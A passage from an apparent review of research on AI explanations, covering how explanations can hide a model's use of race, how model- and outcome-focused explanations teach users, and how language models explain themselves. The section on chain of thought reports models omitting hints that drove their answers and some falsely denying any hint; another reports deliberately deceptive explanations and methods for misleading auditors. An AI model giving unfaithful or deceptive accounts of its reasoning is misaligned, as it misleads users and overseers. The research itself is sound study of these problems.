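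The students rated the completeness of their explanations only after they had lowered their ratings of understanding, so the lower ratings could have influenced their answers about completeness. The loan applicant's postcode had only a small effect on her total, so if the result also holds for explanations that people read, she would notice its absence only as a missing detail, if at all. She also has less knowledge to check an explanation against than the students had. Someone who has used a zipper knows that the teeth must lock together somehow, and can tell when an explanation doesn't say how, but few people have comparable expectations about a scoring model. Readers will probably miss most gaps in explanations of unfamiliar systems, although none of these studies tested this by removing a factor from a full account of an AI and asking readers whether anything was missing.

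### Hiding race and gender from law students

A company could exploit this. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether explanations could make people trust a model they would reject if they saw how it worked. The model advised judges on whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime if released on bail. Its data included 37 facts about each of about 32,000 defendants.

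The researchers first asked 47 law students which facts such a model should and should not use. The students were clearest about excluding race and gender. Most students wanted the model to use earlier spells in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model from readable if-then rules that used race and gender but neither of those two facts. One rule labelled African American men who did not pay rent as risky. The model was right about 83% of defendants in the test data.

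Next, a program generated three explanations of the model, also as if-then rules. It searched for sets of rules that were easy to read and gave the same outputs as the model. The researchers hid race and gender by removing every candidate rule that mentioned them. They also set the program to score rule sets higher for using the facts that students wanted to see. Then 41 of the 47 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and answered whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

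| What students saw | Same output as the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of those four facts | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the two wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the gap between 10% and 70% or more is too large to put down to chance, though the gap between 70% and 88% could be chance. Leaving out race and gender was enough to win most students' trust, and adding the reassuring facts may or may not have won more. Those facts did not help when race and gender were also visible. In their written reasons, students mostly cited whether race and gender appeared. They trusted the model despite a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

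The last explanation was inaccurate as well as partial, because it described the model to students as using a defendant's jail record, which the model did not use. Yet all three explanations scored at least 97% for what the researchers call fidelity.

### Matching the outputs without matching the reasons

Fidelity in this sense is the share of cases in which the explanation's rules give the same output as the model:

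fidelity = 1 − (share of cases where the two outputs differ)

The score does not depend on which facts the rules use, so even an explanation with a perfect score can mislead. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with a case in which each person has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal. The model approves people whose x₂ is at least 0, and users object to its use of x₂. An explanation that uses x₁ instead matches the model every time but never mentions x₂.

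Real facts are rarely identical, but several together can stand in for another. A second proof gives a condition under which a misleading explanation must exist:

e + 2r + a ≤ t

Here e is how often the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model, and r is how often the model disagrees with the best substitute that avoids the objectionable facts. a is the extra disagreement from explaining that substitute without those facts, and t is the most disagreement users will accept. If e and r are each 1% and a is 0.5%, the total is 3.5%, so users who accept 5% could be misled. The better the permitted facts predict race, the smaller r becomes and the easier it is to hide the model's use of race.

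An explanation can also score well on average while omitting a factor that has no stand-in. Suppose a lender's postcode penalty applies to 100 of 1,000 applicants and changes the decision for 20 of them. An explanation that ignores postcodes but gets everything else right would still match 98% of decisions. All its errors would affect applicants in the penalised postcodes, one in five of whom would receive a false account of their refusal.

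### Checking for an omitted factor

To check for omitted factors, an auditor has to test the model itself, and could do so by running it on pairs of cases that differ only in the suspected factor. Changing only a defendant's race would have revealed that the bail model used race, if the auditor tried cases where race could change the decision. In the proof with two equal numbers, the auditor would have to set x₁ and x₂ to different values, which never happens in the data. The test then has the same weakness as removal scores, since a complex model's output may change just because the input is unfamiliar.

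If a model infers race from other facts instead of receiving it as an input, an auditor cannot test its effect by changing the entry for race. The auditor would have to compare how the model treats otherwise similar people of different races, which requires data on race that a lender or court may not have. Either test requires someone to suspect the factor first, and the people affected by a decision can rarely run the model themselves.

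Letting people question the model may help. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the six remaining law students a tool that could answer questions such as how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model, close to the share among students who saw its real rules. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, and these six had already told the researchers which facts a bail model should not use. But a loan applicant who has never thought about postcodes would not know to ask whether the model uses them.

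## What do model-focused and outcome-focused explanations each teach?

A person may understand an AI system well enough for one purpose and not for another. In one experiment, seeing a system's workings and trying inputs each taught people how it behaves. Trying inputs taught them more but took longer. In other experiments, explanations of single decisions helped people describe a game-playing agent but did not reliably help them predict its next move. Few experiments compare the two kinds of explanation directly, so most conclusions about them rest on one or two studies.

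### Four things a user might want to do

The declined loan applicant could use an explanation to predict how the lender would treat someone else, judge whether the decision about her was right, change the result by reapplying with different facts, or spot a fault in the model and ask the lender to correct it. Psychologists call it transfer when people apply what they learned in one situation to another. A good test of an explanation measures transfer to the task its reader faces.

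Suppose the lender deducts 2 points for every £1,000 of debt above £5,000, and the applicant owes £20,000. The outcome-focused explanation "your debt lowered your score by 30 points" is accurate. But if her brother owes £10,000, she might halve the figure and expect him to lose 15 points, when he would lose only 10. The model-focused explanation, which is the rule itself, gives the right answer for both of them. However, she would have to work through all five facts to find which one hurt her application most, while the outcome-focused explanation gives her that result directly.

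She could use either explanation to work out how to change the result. She could calculate from the rules, or read in a counterfactual, that paying off £15,000 would remove the whole penalty and bring her total to 0. Neither explanation helps her much in judging the decision, because she can know the size of a penalty without knowing whether people with more debt repay less often.

The full rules are clearly better for finding faults. If a lender penalises some postcodes, an applicant from another postcode could receive an accurate and complete explanation of the decision on her application without learning about the penalty. Anyone who read the published rules could see it.

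### The same contrast under other names

Experimenters seldom use the labels "model-focused" and "outcome-focused", but several have made the comparison in other terms. Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), in *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems*, studied systems that act on what their sensors detect about a user's situation. They showed more than 200 people examples of such a system at work, gave them different explanations, and tested how well they understood it. The explanations answered four questions:

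- Why did the system do this? (outcome-focused)
- Why did it not do something else? (outcome-focused)
- How could someone get it to produce a particular output? (closer to model-focused, because the answer states conditions that hold across cases)
- What would it do if the readings were different? (outcome-focused, for a case that the user makes up)

People who read why the system behaved as it did understood it better and trusted it more. Those who read why it did not behave differently understood it less well but still performed adequately. The how-to and what-if explanations helped less. These results favour explanations of single outcomes, but people saw those explanations alongside a series of examples and could work out the general rule by comparing cases. Someone using a what-if tool must also decide which readings to try, and learns little from a poor choice. The system was much simpler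 than most current AI models, which would make its rule easier to infer from a few cases.

Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, summarise a later comparison by Wang and Yin of four explanations. One model-focused explanation ranked features by their importance to the model overall. The other three, which were outcome-focused, showed each feature's contribution to one prediction, similar past cases, and a counterfactual. When people felt they knew the subject, the overall ranking and the counterfactual improved their measured understanding, while all four explanations made them feel they understood more. When people knew less about the subject, no explanation improved their understanding.

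Of the two explanations that helped, one was model-focused and the other outcome-focused, and people's knowledge of the subject mattered more than the kind of explanation. For example, people who don't know about lending can't connect "debt matters most" with how lenders think, so they have only a ranked list.

### Showing the workings or letting people try inputs

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng, Wang and colleagues had 199 people use different displays to understand an algorithm that made university admissions decisions. The "white-box" displays were model-focused because they showed how the algorithm worked inside, which the "black-box" displays hid. Some displays were interactive, so people could adjust the inputs and watch the result, and others were static. Each trial with an interactive black-box display was outcome-focused, since it showed only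 what the algorithm decided in one case.

Both approaches improved comprehension. Interactive displays improved it more, but people spent more time on them. Neither the display nor a person's level of comprehension affected trust in the algorithm's decisions.

Kölmel, Becker and colleagues argue in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* that in many comparisons of interactive and static explanations, the interactive group also gets more information. A person who adjusts an applicant's grades ten times sees ten more decisions than a person reading a static page, and may learn more for that reason, whether or not having control helps. Results since 2019 also conflict. According to Kölmel and colleagues, Bove and colleagues found in 2022 that an interactive insurance display raised satisfaction but not measured understanding. In 2023, the same researchers found that people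 learned more about a loan model from several counterfactuals than from one, which fits the idea that the number of examples matters.

Kölmel and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate control from information. They gave 64 students of technical and engineering subjects 30 minutes to study a model with five inputs, labelled A to E, and a yes-or-no output, F. The labels had no meaning, so the students could not use knowledge of the subject. Only A, B and C affected the output, though D and E were related to each other.

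Participants chose from ten cases and could generate as many sets of ten counterfactuals for each as they liked. Sliders controlled which inputs the program was more likely to change in a counterfactual, and could stop it from changing an input. The sliders stayed at neutral in one group, the program moved them at random in another, and participants set them in the third. Afterwards, participants named the inputs that affected the output, predicted the output for new cases, and chose the change most likely to reverse it.

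| Who set the sliders | Cases selected plus sets of counterfactuals generated | Score on the test (out of 10) | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Frustration (higher is worse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 63 | 7.73 | 4.27 | 9.27 |
| The program, at random | 99 | 7.67 | 3.52 | 7.90 |
| The participant | 124 | 7.43 | 3.05 | 12.76 |

People who controlled the sliders explored about twice as much as people with fixed sliders, but they learned no more and felt more frustrated. With about 21 people per group, the study can't rule out that control improved scores by roughly 0.6 points out of ten, but it does rule out a large benefit. Scores were high in every group, so the model may have been too simple for control to help. Only the total scores are safe to use, because the paper's breakdown mistakenly gives averages above 2 for a part with two questions.

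The group with fixed sliders felt the most confident and scored as well as the others. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that this group's confidence reflected an illusion of explanatory depth, but the participants who set the sliders may instead have underestimated what they knew because the controls confused them. All three groups saw counterfactuals, so the experiment does not show how much counterfactuals teach compared with no explanation or with the model's rules.

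### Building a general picture from single decisions

Many explanation tools show one decision at a time and leave users to work out the general pattern. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people can do this. The study used an agent, a program trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results. The agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game and had to attack something in one of four areas of a map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when its own side was damaged.

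The 124 participants were students who had never taken a course on AI. They watched the agent make 14 decisions and predicted each attack before seeing it. One group saw no explanations, one saw heatmaps, one saw bar charts, and one saw both. Heatmaps and bar charts were both outcome-focused because each explained the decision the agent had just made.

The heatmaps showed which objects the agent's calculations depended on. To make one, the researchers changed a single object, for example by turning an enemy into a friend, and measured how much the agent's estimate of its future reward changed. A brighter colour meant a larger change, but did not show whether the object had raised or lowered the estimate.

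The bar charts showed how the agent valued the results of each possible attack. It estimated six types of future reward, such as points for destroying an enemy fort and penalties for damage to a friendly one, and added them up:

total value of an attack = sum of the six estimated rewards for that attack

For example, the agent might predict rewards of +150 and −80 for attacking a large fort, a total of 70, and +100 and −20 for attacking a small one, a total of 80. It would then attack the small fort. Viewers can see from the bars that it accepted a smaller gain to avoid a larger loss.

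At the end, participants described how the agent worked. The researchers marked the answers mainly on four facts, including that the agent tries to maximise its score and that it prefers large, healthy targets. People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = .005), but neither explanation alone significantly improved scores. When the researchers pooled the groups, the bars had a clear effect (p = .012) and the heatmaps a weaker one (p = .086).

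People noticed different things depending on which explanations they saw. Of the 46 participants who mentioned that the agent maximised its score, 36 had seen the bars. Only eight people noticed a flaw in the agent, and all eight had seen the bars. The agent had sometimes attacked its own side at random during training, and it still predicted penalties for this although it no longer did it. Of the 15 people who mentioned that the agent became reckless when it was close to dying, 10 had seen heatmaps. The heatmaps may have helped, but about half of all participants saw them, so a split of 10 to 5 could easily be chance.

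Some people can therefore build a partly correct general picture from explanations of single decisions, and even find a fault in the system. But this took a two-hour session, and few found the fault. The bars also made the task more mentally demanding (p = .007).

Predictions improved much less than descriptions. Success varied widely between decisions, and no group clearly got better with practice. The bars seemed most useful when enemy tanks appeared, because the agent ignored tanks whenever it had another enemy to attack. At one such decision, only 19 people predicted correctly, and about 13 of them had seen the bars. None of the agent's six rewards was for damaging a tank. A short model-focused explanation listing the rewards could have helped everyone predict that the agent would ignore tanks in these situations, but no group received one.

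At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations made the worst predictions and people with no explanation made the best. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to too much information. At one of these decisions, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with no explanation gave that reason, while one with both tried to weigh the agent's own health, the status of each object and the strength of the enemies. The example is persuasive, but the overall pattern is weak evidence. If all four groups were equally good at predicting, chance would put these two groups last and first at three or more of the 14 decisions about one time in ten.

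### Describing the agent better and predicting it no better

Hamid and colleagues found a similar split in the tic-tac-toe experiment described earlier, in which all 69 participants saw explanations. The 34 people with the original version saw charts of the AI's scores for each square. The 35 with the revised version could also hover over a square to read the AI's exact chances of winning, losing and drawing, and saw a list of the five best moves at its previous turn. These additions were also outcome-focused.

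The researchers awarded points for each correct statement about the AI in participants' written answers and deducted points for wrong ones.

| Measure | Original version | Revised version | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description score (higher is better) | 109.12 | 129.06 | .049, one-sided |
| Average prediction error (lower is better) | 0.1133 | 0.1264 | .089, two-sided |

The researchers used a one-sided test for the descriptions because they expected an improvement based on earlier work. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about .10, so the evidence that descriptions improved is no stronger than the evidence that predictions got worse. The description score also rose each time a participant repeated a correct point, so participants could score higher by writing more.

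People with the revised version had 4.56 times the odds of correctly writing that the AI ignored its opponent's moves, and 4.04 times the odds of writing that it picked squares with high scores. But at the ninth move of the first game, only 8 of the 35 people with the revised version predicted the right square, compared with 20 of the 34 with the original. Ten people with the revised version based their predictions on the list of the previous five best moves, which did not include the right square.

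People could learn from the display that the AI picks the square with the highest score, which is true of the model in general. To predict its next move, they also needed to know what the scores would be after the opponent had played, but the display showed only the scores from before that. Similarly, someone may know that a lender declines every applicant with a total below 0, but they can't predict a decision without knowing how many points each fact about the applicant is worth.

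A model-focused explanation can cover every case and still not help people predict what the model will do, because they have to be able to apply the rule as well as read it. In the apartment experiments, people predicted a model's prices best when they saw a calculation with two facts, and worst when they saw one with eight.

### Predicting new cases and combining explanations

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested more strictly than most earlier studies whether people could predict a model's output. They balanced the cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right, and tested people on cases they had seen no explanation for, because an explanation can hint at the output. In a separate test, people saw an input with the model's output and predicted the model's output after the input was changed.

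The models classified either text or tables of personal facts. The researchers compared four explanation methods and a combination of all four. The first was LIME, a feature attribution method. The second showed changes that would move an input across the boundary to a different output, the third gave a rule that was enough to produce the output, and the fourth compared the input with a typical case. All four mostly explained single outputs, so the study measures how well outcome-focused explanations transfer to new cases and does not compare them with the model's full rules.

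Only two effects were clear. LIME helped people predict the outputs of the model that used tables, and the method based on typical cases helped them predict the effect of a change. An explanation can therefore help people with one kind of prediction and not another. Combining all four methods had no clear benefit, and people's ratings of an explanation did not indicate how much it helped them.

*Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) is one of the few direct comparisons of the two kinds under their usual technical names, global and local. People watched clips of agents playing the video game Pac-Man. The global information was the choice of clips, which showed either important moments or random ones. The local information was a heatmap over each clip that marked what the agent was attending to.

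People who saw clips of important moments understood the agents significantly better than people who saw clips of random ones. Adding heatmaps had mixed results, though there was some evidence that they helped people identify the information an agent relied on. People therefore learned more from well-chosen examples of behaviour than from reasons for each action. However, clips are an unusual model-focused explanation because they show what an agent does across situations without stating any of its rules.

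Other combinations have done better. According to Hamid and colleagues, Schraagen and colleagues found that people understood a self-driving car's decisions best when its explanations combined reasons with causes. In the tank game, only people who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than people who saw none. One explanation covered what the agent looked at, and the other covered its goals. But seeing both did not reliably help people predict the agent's moves, and seeing all four methods in Hase and Bansal's study did not reliably improve prediction either. Combining explanations therefore seems more useful for describing a system than for predicting it.

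### Knowing where the AI fails

A person may not need to know how an AI works to decide when to follow its advice. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) proposes giving users short statements of how well an AI performs on particular kinds of case, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The paper distinguishes these statements from explanations of why the AI produced an output. Like a model-focused explanation, such a statement covers many cases, but it gives no information about inputs, rules or weights.

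The researchers recruited 225 people online for three tasks. Each person classified 30 items with no AI, with an AI's answers, or with an AI's answers and descriptions of its weak spots. The researchers simulated the AI so that everyone saw the same number of errors. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five from one difficult group and one of five from another. Participants with an AI read that it was 90% accurate overall, although it was right on only 22 of the 30 items, or 73%.

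| Task | Difficult groups | Accuracy with AI and descriptions, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | About 14 points higher (p < .001) |
| Classifying satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |
| Naming birds | Two species of wren; two species of woodpecker | About 8 points higher (p = .048) |

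People with descriptions did not have significantly higher overall accuracy in any task than people who saw only the AI's answers. The gains in the table therefore come from the AI and the descriptions together, and the experiment does not show how much the descriptions added. People classified satellite images correctly about 90% of the time without help, so an AI that was right 73% of the time could not help them much.

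The woodpecker result is the best evidence that the descriptions help. People could tell the two species apart without an AI, did worse when they saw its answers, and recovered when they also read a description saying that it often confused the two. The description led them to use knowledge they already had.

The descriptions did not significantly improve people's accuracy on the difficult groups of hotel reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people knew the AI was probably wrong but did not know whether to overrule it. Each review was either real or fake, and the AI was right about only three of the ten difficult ones, so choosing the opposite of its answer would have been right for the other seven. People seem not to have treated "20% accurate" as a reason to reverse the answer. It might have worked better to tell them, "The AI is usually wrong about reviews like this, so choose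 the other answer."

The descriptions did not change how much people trusted the AI or how helpful they found it. A developer must also find the AI's weak spots before describing them. A user of the lender's model could learn from such a description that the model often misjudges self-employed applicants, and ask a person to check those cases, but would not learn why the model misjudges them or how to get a loan.

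### Reasons from the subject instead of the model

A designer can also give users reasons that experts in the subject would give. Hind, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *TED: Teaching AI to Explain Its Decisions*, argue that accounts of a model's inner workings often mean little to the people who read them. Their method, Teaching Explanations for Decisions, trains a model on expert reasons as well as on right answers. Each training example has three parts:

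(x, y, e) = (the facts of the case, the right decision, the expert's reason)

In its simplest form, the method combines the decision and the reason into one label. A loan officer might label an old application "decline: too much debt for this income". The model learns to predict the combined label for new applications, and the program then splits it into a decision and a reason. In their two examples, tic-tac-toe and loan repayment, the researchers report highly accurate explanations with no loss of decision accuracy.

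"Accurate" here means that the program gave the same reason as the training data. That reason may be true of the applicant but misdescribe how the model reached its decision. If many past applicants from certain postcodes had too much debt, the model could learn to predict "decline: too much debt" partly from the postcode. An applicant would read a sensible reason in familiar words and not know that her address had counted against her.

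Supporters of the method could reply that most readers want to know whether the decision was justified, and that the loan officer's reason addresses this better than a list of weights. Fok and Weld likewise hold that a reason can help someone check a model's answer without being faithful to the model. The applicant can compare the stated reason with her own income and debt, and object if the figures are wrong. A trainee loan officer may also learn more from the expert's reason.

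This reply does not cover her other needs. If the model relied on her postcode but the reason she was given was her debt, paying it off might not change the result, and nobody could use that reason to find the model's fault. A designer could reduce the problem by changing the fact given in each reason and checking whether the model's decision changes. Users should also know that the reasons imitate an expert's reasons and do not record the model's calculations.

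### Matching the explanation to the task

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people who suffer certain significant harms from a decision based on a high-risk AI system ask the organisation using it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied this right from 2 August 2026. The main elements of a decision are outcome-focused, so an answer could meet the request without giving the person the model's rules. They would need those rules to predict other people's results or find faults that did not affect their own.

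The table brings together the evidence on each ability. "Untested" means that none of the experiments above measured it.

| Explanation | Predict new cases | Judge this case | Change the result | Correct the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's rules or workings (model-focused) | Helps if the rules are few and simple | Can distract people from an unusual fact that exposes an error | Possible if the user can apply the rules; untested | Helped people train a message sorter, when combined with reasons for each message |
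| Feature attribution or heatmap (outcome-focused) | Helps in some tasks | Often makes people accept wrong answers as well as right ones | Poor guide, because readers misjudge which changes would help | Can reveal that a model relies on the wrong thing |
| Bars showing how an agent values results (outcome-focused) | Helped with some moves | Untested | Untested | Eight people found a flaw with them |
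| Counterfactual (outcome-focused) | Good scores with a simple model, but no comparison without explanations | Untested | Names one change that would work | Can leave a fault hidden |
| Trying inputs (outcome-focused, repeated) | Improved comprehension more than seeing the workings, but took longer | Untested | Lets users look for a change that works | Works only if the user tries the right input |
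| Statement of where the AI fails (neither) | Warns of likely errors, not of particular outputs | Helped with woodpeckers but not with short or excited reviews | No help | Shows where the fault is, but not its cause |
| An expert's reason (neither) | Untested | May help if the user can check it | Works only if the model also uses that reason | Can hide the real cause |

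## What happens when a language model writes the explanation?

A loan model trained on experts' reasons can attach a sensible reason to a decision that other factors produced. Chatbots can do the same for almost any answer. The methods behind heatmaps and feature attributions calculate their scores from the model, so the scores depend on the model even when they are inaccurate. A language model writes its explanation the way it writes everything else, by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. Nothing in that process checks the explanation against the calculations that led to the answer, and the text is usually fluent whether or not the explanation is accurate. In the architecture experiment, GPT-4o (2024) wrote both the true and the false explanations.

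Some explanations come after the answer, so they cannot have influenced it. Others come before it as a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning that the model writes before answering. A chain of thought can affect the answer because the model takes its own earlier text into account, but anything in the prompt can affect it too. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to write long chains of thought.

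Many chatbot explanations are also more about the topic than about the model. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses "explanation" to mean the details that support an answer, whether or not they describe how the model reached it. Readers can easily confuse these supporting details with a description of how the model reached its answer.

### Hints that the explanation leaves out

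One way to test a chain of thought is to add text to the prompt that will affect the answer. Turpin and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 (2022) and Claude 1.0 (2023) in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), text suggesting a particular answer shifted the models' answers significantly, but their reasoning did not mention it.

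Suppose a loan officer asks a chatbot to assess an application and adds, "I'd probably decline this one." The chatbot recommends declining and cites the applicant's debt as the reason. Everything it says about the debt may be true, but the officer would take the explanation as independent support for her view when her own remark had led the chatbot to recommend declining.

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, published as *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Its researchers counted how often the chain of thought mentioned a hint that had led the model to switch to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) 39% of the time.

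If the officer's remark and the applicant's debt both affected the recommendation, the paragraph about debt is accurate but partial. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. But *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* also describes reasoning models that falsely wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using one.

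Hint tests have become less informative as models have improved. Mayne, Kang and colleagues point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that the tests work only if the hint changes the answer, which happens less often with newer models. The tests can also make attempts to fix the problem look more effective than they are. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues cite a training method by Hase and Potts in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) that improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 points on more general questions.

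Karvonen and colleagues looked for causes that nobody had planted. An AI agent searched responses to real users' messages for unexpected behaviour, edited the messages, and collected new responses to see whether the behaviour continued. In one case, Gemma 3 27B (2025) had to explain a program containing a function that picks random numbers, and it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. The names of two of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses.

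When the researchers applied the method to reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the chain of thought, and some unfaithful chains of thought. The method selects strange behaviour, so it cannot measure how often typical explanations are wrong.

### False reasons for true and false headlines

A language model can also write false reasons on request. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, tested their effect on 1,192 people in the United States. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict on each, and could then change the rating. Some saw only a label, such as "This is FALSE", and others also saw a reason. About half of the verdicts were deceptive.

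The reasons came from a version of GPT-3, a model introduced in 2020. The researchers had it complete both "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because..." for each statement, then selected from the results. The experiment therefore varied whether the explanations were factually correct, but did not examine whether they accurately described GPT-3.

About half the participants rated trivia and the rest rated news headlines. The trivia set contains at least one error. The paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The results here cover only the headlines.

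| | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a deceptive label alone | +0.71 points | −1.72 points |
| Further effect of a deceptive explanation | +0.32 points | −0.72 points |

All four effects were statistically significant. The explanation contributed about 30% of the combined effect for both kinds of headline, so most of the harm came from the label. In the tissue experiments, too, an AI's wrong labels misled people even when it gave no reasons.

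Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that false reasons, like false news, may be more novel or emotional. But if people's first ratings were mostly right, honest explanations had less room to change them. Someone who first rated a true headline 4.5 could move up by only half a point after an honest explanation, but down by 3.5 points after a deceptive one.

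Faulty logic made some of the false explanations less convincing. The researchers call an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict is true. One explanation used two claims to support a headline about the broadcaster Newsmax planning to expand: that Newsmax had backed Donald Trump and that it had hired his former campaign manager. Both claims could be true without any plan to expand.

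When deceptive explanations were logically invalid, people's belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower (p = .02). One sentence in the paper calls this an increase, but the coefficient and the heading show a decrease. If people resist bad logic, invalid explanations should have left belief in true headlines higher, because the deceptive explanations called those headlines false. Belief was instead an estimated 0.31 points lower, though this could be chance (p = .13). The evidence that people resist bad logic therefore comes only from the false headlines.

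Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not significantly protect people from deceptive explanations. People who called themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation (p = .02).

### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

An explanation's length and tone can mislead readers even if nobody intends to deceive them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read a model's explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 (2022) and PaLM 2 (2023) had answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini (2024) had answered trivia questions. The researchers expected most participants to know too little to judge the multiple-choice answers themselves.

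A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, but readers do not normally see these probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues used them to compare the model's confidence with the reader's. In their invented example, the model gives its chosen answer a probability of 46%, but a reader of the explanation thinks the answer is 95% likely to be correct. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers recorded the model's choice before asking it to explain that choice, so the explanation could not have affected the answer.

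The 122 people who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. The choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Anyone who expected a chatbot to do better would have been overconfident whatever the explanation looked like.

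The other 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how certain they sounded. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. This result does not depend on how hard the questions were. When the wording matched the model's own confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

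In the bird study, by contrast, confident wording had no detectable effect on whether people followed the AI's advice. The birders could examine the bird themselves, whereas people in the other study were reading about an unfamiliar subject and had little except the explanation to judge by. The bird study also measured whether people followed the advice, while the other study asked them to estimate the chance that an answer was right, which they could do without following it.

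### Contradictions, sources and trust

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo. The participants treated contradictions in a response as a warning sign and looked for sources to check its claims. The researchers then tested the effects of contradictions and sources on 308 people, who answered difficult questions with help from an imaginary model called Theta. ChatGPT and the AI search service Perplexity had written Theta's responses in advance. The paper appeared in April 2025, so it used versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity no newer than that.

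Each participant saw both right and wrong answers, with and without explanations, and with and without clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on the answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations improve decisions when people can use them to verify an answer.

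Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. People relied less on those wrong answers than on answers with consistent explanations or no explanation. But the researchers did not add the contradictions, so something else about those three questions could have made people suspicious.

The benefit of sources depends on their quality and on whether people open them. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI search engines that found many inaccurate sources and unsupported statements, and an experiment in which people rarely clicked on the links. In their own study, people were less likely to ask a follow-up question when they had an explanation, sources or both. Follow-up questions are one of the few ways a reader could discover what an explanation omits.

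Since explanations tend to make people accept an answer, an AI system could show them only to people who trust it too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this idea on lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients. Each person worked through 30 cases, learned the right answer after each one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

Doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust in it was low, compared with 40% otherwise. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. Having the system give reasons for its recommendation when trust was low, and reasons the recommendation might be wrong when trust was high, reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%.

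Those are the best results, from groups of 30 lay people or 20 doctors. Most of the experiments used a simulated AI, though the approach also worked with a real language model. But in everyday use, people seldom learn the right answer after each case or report their trust, and the researchers could not accurately infer trust from people's behaviour. The approach uses explanations to correct a person's level of trust, and can succeed without teaching anyone how the AI works.

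### Which steps mattered?

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) directly tested whether readers understand a chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1-0528 (May 2025) and Qwen3-32B (April 2025) wrote reasoning for 15 simple maths problems. The researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept the rest, and had the model write the next sentence again. If the meaning of that next sentence changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

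Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. For each, they had to identify which one of four earlier sentences had influenced a target sentence. They also saw how the target would begin without the sentence that had influenced it. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. On 25 questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was correct on only ten of them.

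One problem shows why the task is so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The candidates include a sentence that restates these numbers and the remark "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The correct choice is the remark, because without it the model begins planning what to work out first, whereas it can still get the 60 metres from the original problem if the restatement is removed.

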